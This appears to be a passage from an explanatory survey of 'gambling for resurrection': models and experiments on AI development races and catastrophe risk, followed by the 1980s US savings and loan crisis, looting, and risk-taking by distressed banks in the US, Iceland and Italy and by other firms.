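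In Polborn's numerical example, the benefit of winning is only a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe. With two players, if a technology that is 10% stronger wins 57% of the time, the probability of catastrophe is about 7% even in the safest outcome the players can sustain. If the same advantage wins 95% of the time, the probability is about 42%. The risk rises because a small lead is more decisive, which also makes a race resemble a deadline.

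Polborn finds that two rivals are the worst case, because with more players a small advantage is less likely to settle the outcome. But in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams usually increase the danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that splitting an industry into more firms raises the risk, because the firms shift a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) In their model, when the market is larger than a critical size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected payoff for them. This resembles a failing bank's losing bet, except that every firm in the race makes it, not only one that is about to fail.

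*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a reason why the size of a catastrophe may not deter anyone. If the catastrophe would hurt both rivals equally whoever caused it, the harm doesn't affect either side's decision about whether to move first. This holds only if each side believes the other would take the same risk if it held back. If holding back would make a catastrophe less likely, the harm becomes a reason to wait.

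### Where the laggard gambles and the leader does not

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both. A state that pauses develops with maximum safety but is less likely to win. A safe win is worth 1, and the loss from a catastrophe can be many times larger.

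Suppose the winner takes everything and the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. By racing while the frontrunner pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The formulas in the paper then imply three outcomes:

- If a catastrophe costs less than about 1.4 times the value of a safe win, both states race.
- If it costs between about 1.4 and 3.6 times that value, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.
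- If it costs more than about 3.6 times that value, both pause.

In the middle range, the laggard behaves much like the contestant who is 10 points behind. Its choice also depends on the payoff for losing. If second place were worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the laggard would pause once the loss from a catastrophe exceeded about 2.2. In the model, each state chooses only once, so it has no chance to react, and it cannot choose an intermediate policy such as continuing with extra safeguards.

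In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that respond to each other over time, choosing at every moment how fast to develop their technology while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. When that risk is low, both firms racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither would gain by changing course alone. When the risk is high, that equilibrium disappears, but one in which the leader holds back near the safe level remains. The firm behind still races until it catches up, but it is not gambling, because racing adds no danger while its technology is less advanced than the leader's. Fudenberg and Koh also cite older models of research races in which firms that fall behind become discouraged.

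Their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes two identical firms that can stop permanently. If each can immediately see the other stop and knows the other is rational, both stop by a definite point. If each thinks it too likely that the other will never stop, both race until disaster strikes, because of mistrust and not because either is behind.

Information about rivals is more helpful in the two papers than in Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*. There, teams choose their safety levels once, so knowing that a rival is close only makes them more reckless. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can see a rival slow down and respond by slowing down too. But faster detection can backfire, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

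### Experiments with an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of online participants play as competing companies. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front won 100 units but risked a setback that wiped out their whole payoff. The risk rose with how often that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

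Neither of the researchers' two preregistered predictions held. Unsafe choices were no less common with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step behind was associated with about a third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). It also disappears when the player's own last choice was Unsafe. The opponent's last choice was a stronger and more consistent predictor, as people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so.

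The rules also make it harder to interpret this as gambling for resurrection. Only players who won or tied could suffer the setback, so a player who was sure to lose earned an extra 1.4 units per round from choosing Unsafe, at no risk. For someone far behind, Unsafe was therefore the better choice even without a chance of catching up.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game, including versions with three to five players. In these larger races, OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. With instructions describing a risk-seeking executive, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. This is probably because players that often choose Unsafe move faster and so are more likely to be leading. For GPT-5.4-nano, rank made little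 difference.

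## What did insolvent savings and loans do in the 1980s?

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, were American institutions that took deposits and lent most of the money to home buyers. In the early 1980s hundreds of them were insolvent, but they stayed open, kept their deposit insurance and gained new freedom to choose their investments. Their owners were in much the same position as those of the imaginary bank with assets of 95 and debts of 100. Most economists at first explained what followed as gambling.

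### How the thrifts became insolvent

Thrifts borrowed for short periods and lent for long ones. Suppose a thrift has $100 million of 30-year mortgages that pay 8%, and it pays 5% on $100 million of deposits. It earns $3 million a year before expenses. If interest rates rise until it must pay 11% to keep its depositors, it loses $3 million a year before expenses, even if every borrower pays on time.

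According to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), savings and loans (also called thrifts) made a combined profit of $0.8 billion in 1980, then lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. In those three years, 118 thrifts with combined assets of $43 billion failed. Only 143 had failed in the previous 45 years, with combined assets of $4.5 billion.

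Many more were insolvent but still open. At the end of 1982, 415 thrifts had debts that exceeded their tangible assets, meaning assets other than accounting entries such as goodwill. They held $220 billion in assets, about a third of the industry's total. Regulation had steered thrifts into long-term mortgages, so the rise in interest rates was enough to make them insolvent, even without reckless lending.

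### Why the government let them stay open

The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), a separate fund that insured thrift deposits, had $6.3 billion in reserves. A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, so the reserves would have covered only about a quarter of that.

The Reagan administration opposed spending cash on the problem and did not want to alarm the public by closing many thrifts at once. Many officials also believed that the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. Roger Mehle, a Treasury official, pointed out that thrifts received their mortgage payments in cash, while most of the interest they owed was simply credited to savings accounts. He was right about the thrifts' cash flow but did not address their insolvency.

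The government therefore chose **forbearance**, which means letting an insolvent or undercapitalised institution stay open. To do this legally, the thrifts' regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, made it easier for them to count as solvent. It cut the capital requirement from 5% of insured deposits to 4% in November 1980 and 3% in January 1982. It also let a thrift that sold mortgages at a loss spread the loss over ten years and record the remaining loss as an asset.

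The most important change was to the accounting for goodwill. Suppose a healthy thrift took over an insolvent one that had $100,000 of deposits and a $100,000 mortgage now worth only $80,000 because interest rates had risen. The buyer recorded the missing $20,000 as an asset called goodwill. From July 1982 it could write off the goodwill over 40 years, at $500 a year, but report the mortgage's expected return to full value as income over about ten years, at $2,000 a year. The takeover therefore raised reported profit by $1,500 a year for a decade. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up two thirds of the industry's capital as the regulator measured it.

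Thrifts also gained wider powers. Laws passed in 1980 and 1982 raised deposit insurance from $40,000 to $100,000 per account, removed the ceilings on deposit rates and let thrifts lend developers the full appraised value of a project. The Board dropped a rule that a shareholder-owned thrift must have at least 400 shareholders, so one person could own a thrift outright. Texas, California and Florida gave the thrifts they chartered even more freedom.

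Supervision weakened at the same time. In 1984 the Board paid its examiners an average of $24,775, compared with $32,505 at the FDIC, and thrifts often hired the experienced ones away. In September 1983 the Board moved its office for the Southwest from Little Rock to Dallas. Examinations in the district fell by a third and stayed low for the next two years. Gan cites a report that most thrifts in Texas had no examination between 1983 and 1985.

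### Forbearance as a gamble

The government was itself gambling for resurrection by waiting. The insurance fund could not meet its likely obligations, but a large fall in interest rates might rescue it, and the officials who chose to wait would not have to cover the losses if rates stayed high.

The bet that interest rates would fall was reasonable, and it partly succeeded. Rates fell sharply, and many traditional thrifts were profitable again in 1983. But thrifts holding 35% of the industry's assets were still insolvent by the tangible measure.

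The FDIC faced a similar problem with mutual savings banks, which also held long-term mortgages. It let some weak ones stay open but limited what they could do while they waited for interest rates to fall. Akerlof and Romer (1993) report in *Looting* that the FDIC spent about $7 billion on these banks between 1981 and 1986. Thrifts had four times as many assets, so Akerlof and Romer estimate that the same policy would have cost about $28 billion for thrifts. Waiting was affordable when the regulator stopped insolvent institutions from taking new risks. With the thrifts, the government bet that rates would fall and also let the owners bet on property with insured deposits.

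### Rapid growth and property loans

Thrift assets grew 56%, from $686 billion at the end of 1982 to $1,068 billion at the end of 1985. Bank assets grew about 24% over the same period. Thrifts also moved away from home lending, with mortgage loans falling from 78% of their assets in 1981 to 56% in 1986. Some of the money went into casinos, ski resorts and windmill farms, but the FDIC attributes most failures after 1982 to loans for buying land and constructing buildings.

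Such loans produced immediate profits on paper. Suppose a developer asked for $1 million for two years. The thrift might add a $40,000 fee and $240,000 in interest to the loan, then pay itself both out of the $1.28 million. It could then report income although the developer had paid nothing, and the loan could not go into default until the two years were up. A thrift that grew fast enough could cover the defaults on old loans with the fees on new ones. In 1983 and 1984, loan fees provided almost all the net income of the fastest-growing thrifts.

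Depositors who wanted high rates supplied the money for this growth. Empire Savings and Loan of Mesquite, near Dallas, grew from about $13 million to more than $300 million between 1981 and 1983. It paid about one percentage point more than banks did for large deposits, which made up over 90% of its debts when it failed in March 1984. Brewer and Mondschean, whom the FDIC cites, found that weakly capitalised thrifts paid extra interest even on fully insured deposits. Insured savers need no compensation for risk, so these thrifts probably paid more because they badly wanted the money.

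Other lenders had to compete with insolvent thrifts for deposits. By 1987 even sound banks and thrifts in Texas were paying depositors at least half a percentage point more than lenders elsewhere. Hellmann and colleagues' model predicts this effect.

Then the property market collapsed. Oil prices crashed in 1986, and a new tax law made property less attractive to investors. According to Gan, prices of good office buildings in the Southwest fell by 30% between 1985 and 1987. The number of thrifts that were insolvent even under the Board's lenient accounting rose from 71 at the end of 1984 to 225 two years later. The FSLIC still lacked the money to close them. In 1989 Congress abolished the FSLIC and the Board and paid for a proper clean-up. In 1991 it passed a law to make regulators act sooner.

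The final cost was about $160 billion, of which taxpayers paid $132 billion. This is more than six times the $25 billion estimate for early 1983, but part of the increase is interest. At the Treasury bill rate, $25 billion would have grown to roughly $50 billion in ten years, so waiting roughly tripled the bill if the estimate is about right. The estimate assumes that the insolvent thrifts' debts exceeded their tangible assets by 10%. The true gap may have been larger, since Akerlof and Romer put the whole industry's shortfall at more than $100 billion when interest rates were near their peak.

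### Did the owners choose the risk?

Comparing thrifts whose owners had different incentives is a better test for gambling than looking at the size of losses, because careful lenders also lost money when the Texas property market collapsed. About four fifths of thrifts in 1980 were **mutuals**, which legally belonged to their depositors. The rest were **stock thrifts**, which belonged to shareholders. Shareholders could profit from risk-shifting, whereas a mutual's managers had much less to gain from it and could lose their jobs.

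Esty (1997), in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, found that profits varied more at stock thrifts than at mutuals between 1982 and 1988. Thrifts that converted from mutual to stock ownership then held more risky assets, and their profits became more variable. Akerlof and Romer cite failure rates from his earlier work, in which 26.8% of stock thrifts failed between 1983 and 1988, compared with 8.1% of mutuals.

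Geography probably explains some of that difference. Most U.S. thrifts were mutuals, but most Texas thrifts were stock thrifts, so the Texas crash would have raised the failure rate of stock thrifts even if both kinds had lent in the same way. The conversions are better evidence because the same thrift can be compared before and after a change of ownership. Even so, the people who sought conversion may already have wanted to take risks.

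A companion paper, *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (Esty, 1997), follows two thrifts from 1983 to 1988. They had been similar before 1983, but one became a stock thrift and the other stayed mutual. The stock thrift adopted a riskier strategy only after it converted, and its controlling shareholders received large payments before it eventually failed.

The difference between mutual and stock thrifts appeared again a generation later. Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger (2025), in *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust*, found that small mutuals failed much less often than small stock thrifts in 2007–13, even after allowing for local economic shocks and other differences between them. Among loan concentrations, only those in construction and land predicted failure.

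These comparisons show that shareholders' incentives matter, but they do not isolate thrifts that were about to fail. Gan comes closer to doing so by using the Texas crash, which turned the average thrift's profit into a loss by 1986. If the theory is right, such a shock should make thrifts with a valuable franchise more cautious and lead the others to take as much risk as they can.

Gan measured a thrift's risk by the share of assets it invested directly in property and by its use of brokered deposits, which middlemen collect from savers around the country and place wherever rates are high. From 1984 to 1987, the average Texas thrift raised its direct property investment from 0.96% to 2.28% of assets and its brokered deposits from 3.96% to 7.68%. Averages elsewhere in the country barely changed.

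Texas thrifts also came to differ more in their use of brokered deposits. In 1984, brokered deposits as a share of assets were about 12 percentage points higher at a thrift at the 90th percentile than at one at the 10th. By 1987 the gap was 24 points, while in the rest of the country it stayed at about 3. Gan estimated each thrift's franchise value from its profits before the crash, the number of competitors in its town and other local conditions. City thrifts with low franchise value were more likely to increase their risk, and those with high franchise value were more likely to reduce it.

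This is good evidence that thrifts responded to what they had to lose, but the effect did not appear among rural thrifts, probably because developers had overbuilt mainly in the cities. The result for brokered deposits was weaker than the one for property, and franchise value did not predict which thrifts failed.

### The thrifts that recovered

If gambling was so tempting, it matters whether weak thrifts could survive without it. In *Troubled Savings and Loan Institutions*, DeGennaro, Lang and Thomson (1991) followed the 300 largest thrifts whose net worth was below 5% of assets at the end of 1979. Ten years later, 13% had recovered, meaning they were still open with net worth of at least 5% of assets. Regulators had closed 25%, 30% had merged with other institutions, and 32% were still open but weak.

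Thrifts that recovered and those that did not had similar assets and debts in 1979. By 1985, those that did not recover held more land loans, commercial property loans and junk bonds (high-interest debt of risky companies). They had also grown faster, by 37% a year compared with 28%. Ordinary savers' deposits funded only 54% of their assets, compared with 75% at the thrifts that recovered. Their riskier portfolios did not bring in significantly more income.

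Thrifts could therefore recover by lending cautiously, though few did. But the study cannot show how good a bet risky lending looked when the owners chose it. Land loans failed because the market crashed, and if the boom had lasted another five years, some of the gamblers would have been among the 13% that recovered. The thrifts that recovered also raised more new capital from investors, which strengthened their finances however they lent.

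DeGennaro and his co-authors tried several statistical methods and could not tell from the 1979 accounts which thrifts would recover. Regulators who granted forbearance to all of them could not have known which would use the time to rebuild and which would gamble. DeGennaro and his co-authors call the policy "at best a long-shot bet" with taxpayers' money.

### What changed in 1989

If owners took risks because they expected lenient treatment, they should have become more careful when the leniency ended. In February 1989 President George H. W. Bush proposed replacing the FSLIC, which had sometimes given failed thrifts money to keep operating, with an agency that would only sell or liquidate them. Sharma and Banerjee (2019), in *Risk-Shifting, Regulation, and Government Assistance*, compared 1,015 thrifts in 1987–88 and 1989–90 and found that those with a high risk of failure shifted towards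 securities, which are safe and easy to sell, relative to those with a low risk.

Stock thrifts made the same shift relative to mutuals. Sharma and Banerjee estimate that without the policy change, the stock thrifts in their sample would have lent $2.14 billion more and held $4.5 billion less in securities. Stock thrifts also relied less on brokered deposits.

The results are mixed, since construction and land loans rose at stock thrifts relative to mutuals. Securities holdings fell in the sample as a whole, so some of the shift may reflect risky thrifts selling less rather than buying more. The 1989 law also raised capital requirements, limited commercial property loans and banned junk bonds, so it is hard to separate the effect of ending assistance from the effects of the new rules. The sample leaves out thrifts that failed before 1989, which probably included many of the biggest risk-takers.

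### The case for looting

Akerlof and Romer argue that gambling cannot explain how the worst thrifts behaved. An owner who is gambling wants to keep as much as he can if his loans pay off, so he has reason to check borrowers and keep costs down. Many failed thrifts did neither. They kept no proper records of their loans, did not verify what borrowers told them and sometimes lent without an application.

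Akerlof and Romer's explanation is looting. They distinguish going for broke, which means gambling on success, from going broke on purpose. Their model compares two amounts:

- V is the true value of the thrift to its owners if they run it well.
- M is the most that the owners can take out before it fails.

In the basic model, the owners run the thrift properly if its value when run that way exceeds the most they can take out of it. If they can take out more than that value, they do so and let the thrift default. The model has no uncertainty, so the owners are not hoping for a lucky result.

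Suppose a thrift has assets worth $100 million and owes $97 million, so its true net worth, V, is $3 million. The regulator also counts $8 million of worthless goodwill, so the thrift's reported net worth is $11 million. If the rules require it to keep $3 million, the owners can pay themselves $8 million, which they raise by taking in new deposits. The thrift now owes $105 million, and when it fails, the insurer must cover a shortfall of $5 million.

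So far the owners have gained exactly what the insurer has lost. But once they plan to default, they no longer care what the assets are worth, so they will make a loan that adds $1 million to reported profit even if it destroys $10 million of true value. The reported profit lets them take out another $1 million, and the insurer's loss rises from $5 million to $16 million. Akerlof and Romer chose the word looting because rioters also destroy far more than they steal.

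Unlike a gambler for resurrection, a looter need not be close to failure. The thrift in the example was solvent, and its owners made it insolvent because they made more money that way. The changes of the early 1980s encouraged looting. Lenient accounting raised M, and the end of deposit-rate ceilings lowered V by removing what was left of thrifts' franchise value.

Most of the looting that Akerlof and Romer describe was illegal, so they extend the model to let owners increase M through fraud, at the risk of prosecution. Sometimes regulators approved the deals without seeing what they were worth. In 1988 the Southmark Corporation gave a group of companies to San Jacinto Savings, a thrift it owned, in exchange for property. An investment bank valued the companies at $140.6 million, but by 1990 it was clear that they had negative value.

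At Empire, developers and the thrift's owners sold land back and forth at rising prices, which a friendly appraiser could then cite to support large loans. Empire eventually paid finder's fees to anyone who could bring in a new "developer" with a clean financial statement. Texas thrifts financed some buildings so poor that they were fit only for demolition. Such projects seem to offer little to an owner who hoped to save his thrift.

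Akerlof and Romer also suggest that looters misled honest developers, who took rising land prices as a sign of demand. In their model, if only a tenth of honest developers know the true demand, looting raises land prices ten times as much as it would if all of them did. They cite the Dallas and Fort Worth area, where developers built about 20 million square feet of offices in 1985 although 23% of existing space was empty. Developers in Houston, where 24% was empty, built only 3.5 million. Part of the difference is that Houston depended more on oil and its downturn began earlier. Reckless lending by gamblers would also have pushed up land prices, so either motive could explain the building boom.

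### How much of the loss was gambling?

Akerlof and Romer compare the actual cost, about $140 billion in 1993 dollars, with the slightly less than $60 billion it would have been if every thrift had performed like the mutuals after 1982. The difference of about $80 billion is a rough estimate of how much gambling and looting together added to the cost. It is probably too high, because stock thrifts were concentrated in Texas and would have lost more than mutuals there even with ordinary lending. The remaining $60 billion is mostly the original losses from interest rates, plus accumulated interest.

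They estimate the cost of looting alone at $54 billion by adding up the costs of thrifts that government investigators suspected of fraud. They call this "at best an order of magnitude estimate". The total counts every loss at those thrifts, including honest mistakes, failed gambles and losses left over from the 1970s, but it omits looting that investigators did not notice and some notorious cases, such as Empire. It could therefore be too high or too low.

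The statistical studies do not settle how much of this was gambling and how much was looting, because their main findings fit both. Low franchise value encourages both, since owners have less to lose if the thrift fails. Shareholders have more reason than a mutual's managers to do either, and stricter supervision discourages both. DeGennaro and colleagues looked for signs of self-dealing and found that failed thrifts spent no more on directors' fees, offices and travel than thrifts that recovered. But looters had little need to inflate these expenses if they could sell overvalued land to their own thrifts.

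Missing paperwork is stronger evidence for looting, though it also has an innocent explanation. The FDIC says that fraud was not widespread at most thrifts, but that few had managers who understood construction lending, and many lenders assumed that property prices would keep rising. A lender who believes that may not check the borrower, since he expects the land to cover the debt. This can explain sloppy records, but not staged land sales or finder's fees for fake developers.

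Owners could also gamble and take money out at the same time. In Esty's paired case, the stock thrift took more risk than the other thrift and paid its controlling shareholders generously before it failed. An owner who collected fees and dividends each year while hoping for a property boom would profit whether or not the boom came, and his thrift's accounts might look the same as a pure gambler's until the loans fell due.

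## Do most distressed banks and firms gamble?

The savings and loans of the 1980s, the best-known case of failing lenders taking wild risks, may not be typical. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2020), in *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?*, followed 15,915 American commercial banks in 1985–1994 and 8,131 in 2005–2014, using their quarterly filings. On average, distressed banks reduced their risk and **deleveraged** over the following year. Deleveraging means reducing debt relative to equity, for example by selling assets, cutting dividends or issuing shares.

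### What distressed American banks did

Ben-David and colleagues counted a bank as distressed if it was among the weakest tenth on both equity as a share of assets and Z-score. The Z-score is the bank's average return on assets plus its equity ratio, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. It estimates how large a loss, in standard deviations, would wipe out the bank's equity. A bank that breaks even on average, with equity of 5% of assets and a standard deviation of 0.5% in its quarterly returns, scores 10. The median bank scored 93 in the first period and 160 in the second.

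About 4% of the quarterly observations in the first period and 3% in the second met both tests. Banks that met them were over 20 percentage points more likely to fail within three years than otherwise similar banks. Only about 2% of all banks failed within three years. The distressed banks were also losing about 7% of their equity every quarter. At that rate, equity of 4.3% of assets, the average for distressed banks in the first period, would fall to about 3.2% after a year if the bank did nothing.

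Distressed banks' equity ratios rose compared with those of other banks. The 2019 version of the paper by Ben-David and colleagues puts the rise within a year at about 0.80 percentage points in the first period and 0.55 in the second. The 2020 version treats the crisis years separately and puts the rise at about 0.8 points in both periods outside a crisis. In 2009–2011, the rise was only about 0.3 points at distressed banks that received no money from the government's rescue fund, the Troubled Asset Relief Program. It was about 0.8 points at those that did, but the government's money counted as equity. The paper's abstract, last revised in December 2025, still reports that distressed banks reduce debt and risk.

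The banks improved their ratios partly by shrinking. In 1985–1994, distressed banks' assets fell by 8.3% relative to those of other banks, their deposits by 9.3% and their staff by 7.1%. They cut dividends by about a quarter and raised new equity, mostly from their holding companies. They also paid slightly less for deposits, whereas a bank raising money to gamble would have paid more. The results for 2005–2014 were similar.

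### How far the result goes

The evidence that these banks became safer is weaker than the evidence that they shrank. Their Z-scores more than doubled within a year, but some of that increase would have happened whatever they did. A single terrible quarter lowers a bank's Z-score by making its returns look volatile, and that quarter drops out of the four-quarter calculation a year later.

Risk-weighted assets, a regulatory total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe bonds, can fall simply because a bank shrinks. In Ben-David and colleagues' 2019 conference slides, they fell by about 7% of the bank's original assets in 2005–2014. If a bank's risk-weighted assets equal 70% of its total assets, and it shrinks by 8% without changing its mix of assets, they fall by 5.6% of its original assets. Much of the 7% fall may therefore reflect shrinking banks rather than safer loans. Still, none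 of the measures showed the rise in risk that widespread gambling should have produced.

Most of the distressed banks were also solvent, at least according to their accounts. In the worked example with debts of 100, equity of 4.3% of assets corresponds to assets of about 104.5. The owners of such a bank would take the losing bet if they had no franchise to protect, but a franchise worth more than 3 would stop them. The study therefore provides little evidence about banks whose equity has already gone. Reported equity can also be slow to reflect losses. When Ben-David and colleagues measured distress by the market value of banks' shares, the rise in equity ratios was no longer statistically significant. But that test is crude, because it classed a large fraction of banks as distressed during the crisis.

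Supervisors may have forced some of the changes. The 1991 law passed after the thrift crisis requires them to restrict banks with too little capital, which are barred from paying dividends or taking brokered deposits. Ben-David and colleagues got the same result when they left out the banks under these restrictions, and distressed banks were already rebuilding their equity ratios before 1991. But supervisors could order a bank to stop paying dividends both before and after 1991, and the data don't record informal pressure. The study shows how banks behave under supervision, which may differ from what their owners would have done without it.

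Banks that failed within the year dropped out of the main comparison, which could make distressed banks as a group look too cautious if the gamblers were the ones that failed. Ben-David and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis over a single quarter, when few banks had time to fail, and found similar results. They also found that banks that failed later had generally shrunk even more than the others. In 1985–1994, though, the banks that later failed paid higher deposit rates than other distressed banks, which could mean that they were gambling or that they were trying to keep frightened depositors.

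The hardest problem is that an average can hide a few very large gambles. Imagine 100 distressed banks of equal size, of which 95 cut their lending by 10% and five double it. Average lending falls by 4.5%, yet the five could cause most of the eventual losses. Ben-David and colleagues accept that some distressed banks probably take more risk. Their study leaves out thrifts, where the evidence of reckless growth is strongest. The typical distressed commercial bank can be cautious, as the study finds, while a small number of gamblers do great damage.

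### Iceland's banks lend to their owners

Iceland's three big banks, Glitnir, Kaupthing and Landsbanki, collapsed within three days in October 2008. *Gambling for resurrection in Iceland* (Baldursson and Portes, 2013) reconstructs their last year using internal records obtained by an Icelandic parliamentary investigation. From August 2007, international markets became much less willing to lend to the banks. The banks then offered high interest rates to attract savers abroad and lent more to their own shareholders, whereas a cautious bank would have reduced its lending and saved its foreign currency.

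Glitnir's main borrower was Baugur Group, an investment company that had become its controlling shareholder a few months earlier. Glitnir's loans to Baugur and related companies rose from about 40% of the bank's capital at the start of September 2007 to 85% in March 2008. Kaupthing lent another €1 billion between January and October 2008 to companies connected to Robert Tchenguiz, a director of its largest shareholder, while other lenders were trying to reduce their exposure to him. Kaupthing charged him a lower interest rate than it would have paid to borrow in the market.

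The banks also propped up their own share prices. In September 2008 a Qatari investor bought 5.1% of Kaupthing, which reassured the market. But Kaupthing had financed the purchase, and the investor bore no risk.

Baldursson and Portes conclude that the banks gambled for resurrection and lost. They consider another explanation, that owners with well-diversified fortunes tolerate more risk, but think it unlikely because the owners seem to have had much of their wealth in the banks. Their case against looting is less direct. Cheap loans to a director's companies could be a way to take money out of a bank, but the effort to support share prices is easier to understand if the owners still hoped to survive.

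In their judgement, the banks might have survived if they had changed course in the summer of 2007, but the owners had borrowed so heavily that they might not have. A bank can thus take desperate risks even when it has a safer option, if that option would not save the people who control it.

The accounts gave little sign of this. The banks reported healthy profits and capital until they collapsed, and in August 2008 they easily passed the regulator's stress tests. Baldursson and Portes had themselves called the growth of Iceland's banks abroad "a remarkable success story" in a 2007 report for the Iceland Chamber of Commerce, which paid Portes for his work. They later acknowledged that this was wrong in important respects. A study that relies on published accounts, like Ben-David and colleagues', might not have counted the Icelandic banks as distressed.

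### Italian banks and their riskiest customers

*Which Banks Recover From Large Adverse Shocks?* (Bonaccorsi di Patti and Kashyap, 2017) uses Bank of Italy records on individual loans to study 110 Italian banks whose profits collapsed between the late 1980s and the early 2000s. Each bank's return on assets had fallen by at least half and into the bottom quarter of the industry. About a third of the banks recovered within three years.

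According to Chicago Booth's *A Way to Fight Bank Runs—and Regulatory Complexity*, excluding the three largest banks, the banks that recovered cut credit to high-risk firms by an average of 16 percentage points a year. The other banks did not adjust their lending to these firms.

A bank can fail to cut risk without making a new bet. Bonaccorsi di Patti and Kashyap suggest two explanations for this failure. Some banks may have gambled by continuing to support borrowers who would probably default, while others may have had poor managers who did not see the need to cut risk. The banks in the worst condition when profits collapsed went on to lend significantly more to high-risk borrowers, which fits gambling, while those with the safest loans at that point cut such lending, which fits good management. The researchers could not reject either explanation.

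They also define distress by profits, so their distressed group includes banks that still had plenty of capital. The pattern among the worst-hit banks is therefore more relevant than the average.

### American banks drop their hedges

In 2022 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply, which reduced the value of the long-term loans and bonds that banks held. A bank can protect itself with an interest-rate swap, a contract under which it pays a fixed rate and receives a variable one. The swap gains value when rates rise, which offsets some of the loss. A bank that then sells the swap can record a profit immediately, but it will lose more if rates rise further.

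Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, dropped almost all of its interest-rate hedges in 2022 and failed in March 2023. It had hedged about 12% of its securities at the end of 2021 but only 0.4% a year later. *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (Granja, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that dropping the hedges raised the duration of the bank's assets from 3.7 to 5.6 years. Duration measures sensitivity to interest rates, so a further one-percentage-point rise in rates would reduce the assets' value by about 5.6% instead of 3.7%.

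Other banks also cut their hedges. Among listed banks that reported hedges, the 25% that made the largest cuts reduced the hedged share of their securities by about 30 percentage points. Banks with less capital, and those that relied more on uninsured deposits, tended to cut their hedges more.

These banks were betting that rates would fall, and their creditors and the deposit insurer would bear much of the loss if they didn't. Jiang, Matvos and colleagues (2023), in *Limited Hedging and Gambling for Resurrection by U.S. Banks*, called this "reminiscent of classic gambling for resurrection". Granja and colleagues, whose paper replaces that one, keep the comparison but describe the motive as speculation. Their caution is sensible, because a manager who expected rates to fall, or wanted to report a better profit that year, would have sold the same hedges.

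Many banks also avoided showing their losses. Accounting rules let a bank record a bond at cost if it intends to keep the bond until it is repaid. During 2021 and 2022, American banks moved nearly $1 trillion of securities into this category, and Granja and colleagues estimate that this let them avoid reporting about $175 billion of losses. Weaker banks were more likely to do this. Reclassifying the bonds did not make them riskier, but it made it easier for a weak bank to put off raising capital while it waited for rates to fall.

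None of this would show up clearly in the usual measures of bank risk. Capital rules treat American government bonds as free of default risk, so a bank that stops hedging them does not increase its risk-weighted assets. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that banks could raise hidden risks while lowering visible ones, but they think it unlikely that distressed banks do so on average.

### Thrifts that took their risks early

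Evidence that a bank or firm took excessive risks does not show that it was gambling to survive. In Balla and colleagues' study of thrifts from 2007 to 2013, 11.5% of small stock thrifts failed, compared with 2.3% of small mutuals. Ownership accounts for only part of that gap. Their model implies a failure rate of about 2.5% for a thrift with average characteristics, which would rise to about 4.4% if every mutual were a stock thrift.

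But the stock thrifts had increased their risk during the housing boom of 2001–2006, when most of them were healthy. They expanded construction and land lending more than mutuals did. About a quarter of the thrifts with at least 20% of their assets in such loans later failed. Shareholders may have encouraged the risk because they would keep the profits, or managers may have expected the boom to last. Either way, the thrifts that failed were not trying to escape imminent failure when they made the loans.

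The accounts contain one sign of what weak thrifts did later. Thrifts with a lot of uncollected interest recorded as income were more likely to fail. A large amount of such interest can mean that managers are slow to admit that borrowers have stopped paying, which hides losses for a time.

### Oil wells, pension funds and new drugs

Companies outside banking usually have less debt and no deposit insurance, so their owners have more to lose and their lenders have more reason to watch them. The evidence on whether these companies take more risk when they are in distress is mixed.

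Assaf Eisdorfer's *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms* (2008) found, using four decades of data on American companies, that higher volatility was associated with more investment at distressed companies, and that their investments created less value when uncertainty was high. A healthy company usually invests less when the future is uncertain, because it can wait to see whether a project will be profitable. The owners of a company close to bankruptcy may prefer to invest at such times, since a volatile project gives them a chance of a large gain. Both results are expected under risk-shifting, but Eisdorfer inferred it from total investment and did not observe how risky each project was.

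Erik Gilje's *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (2016) measures project risk more directly by studying oil and gas companies, which can drill in proven areas or in unproven ones, where a well is more likely to be dry. As these companies approached distress, they moved away from exploratory drilling. The reduction was greatest at companies with bank loans or debt due soon, which suggests that lenders' ability to demand changes or refuse new credit mattered. The companies also had proportionally more equity to protect than a bank does. Ben-David and colleagues point out that debts averaged 52% of assets in Gilje's sample, compared with more than 90% at the banks in theirs.

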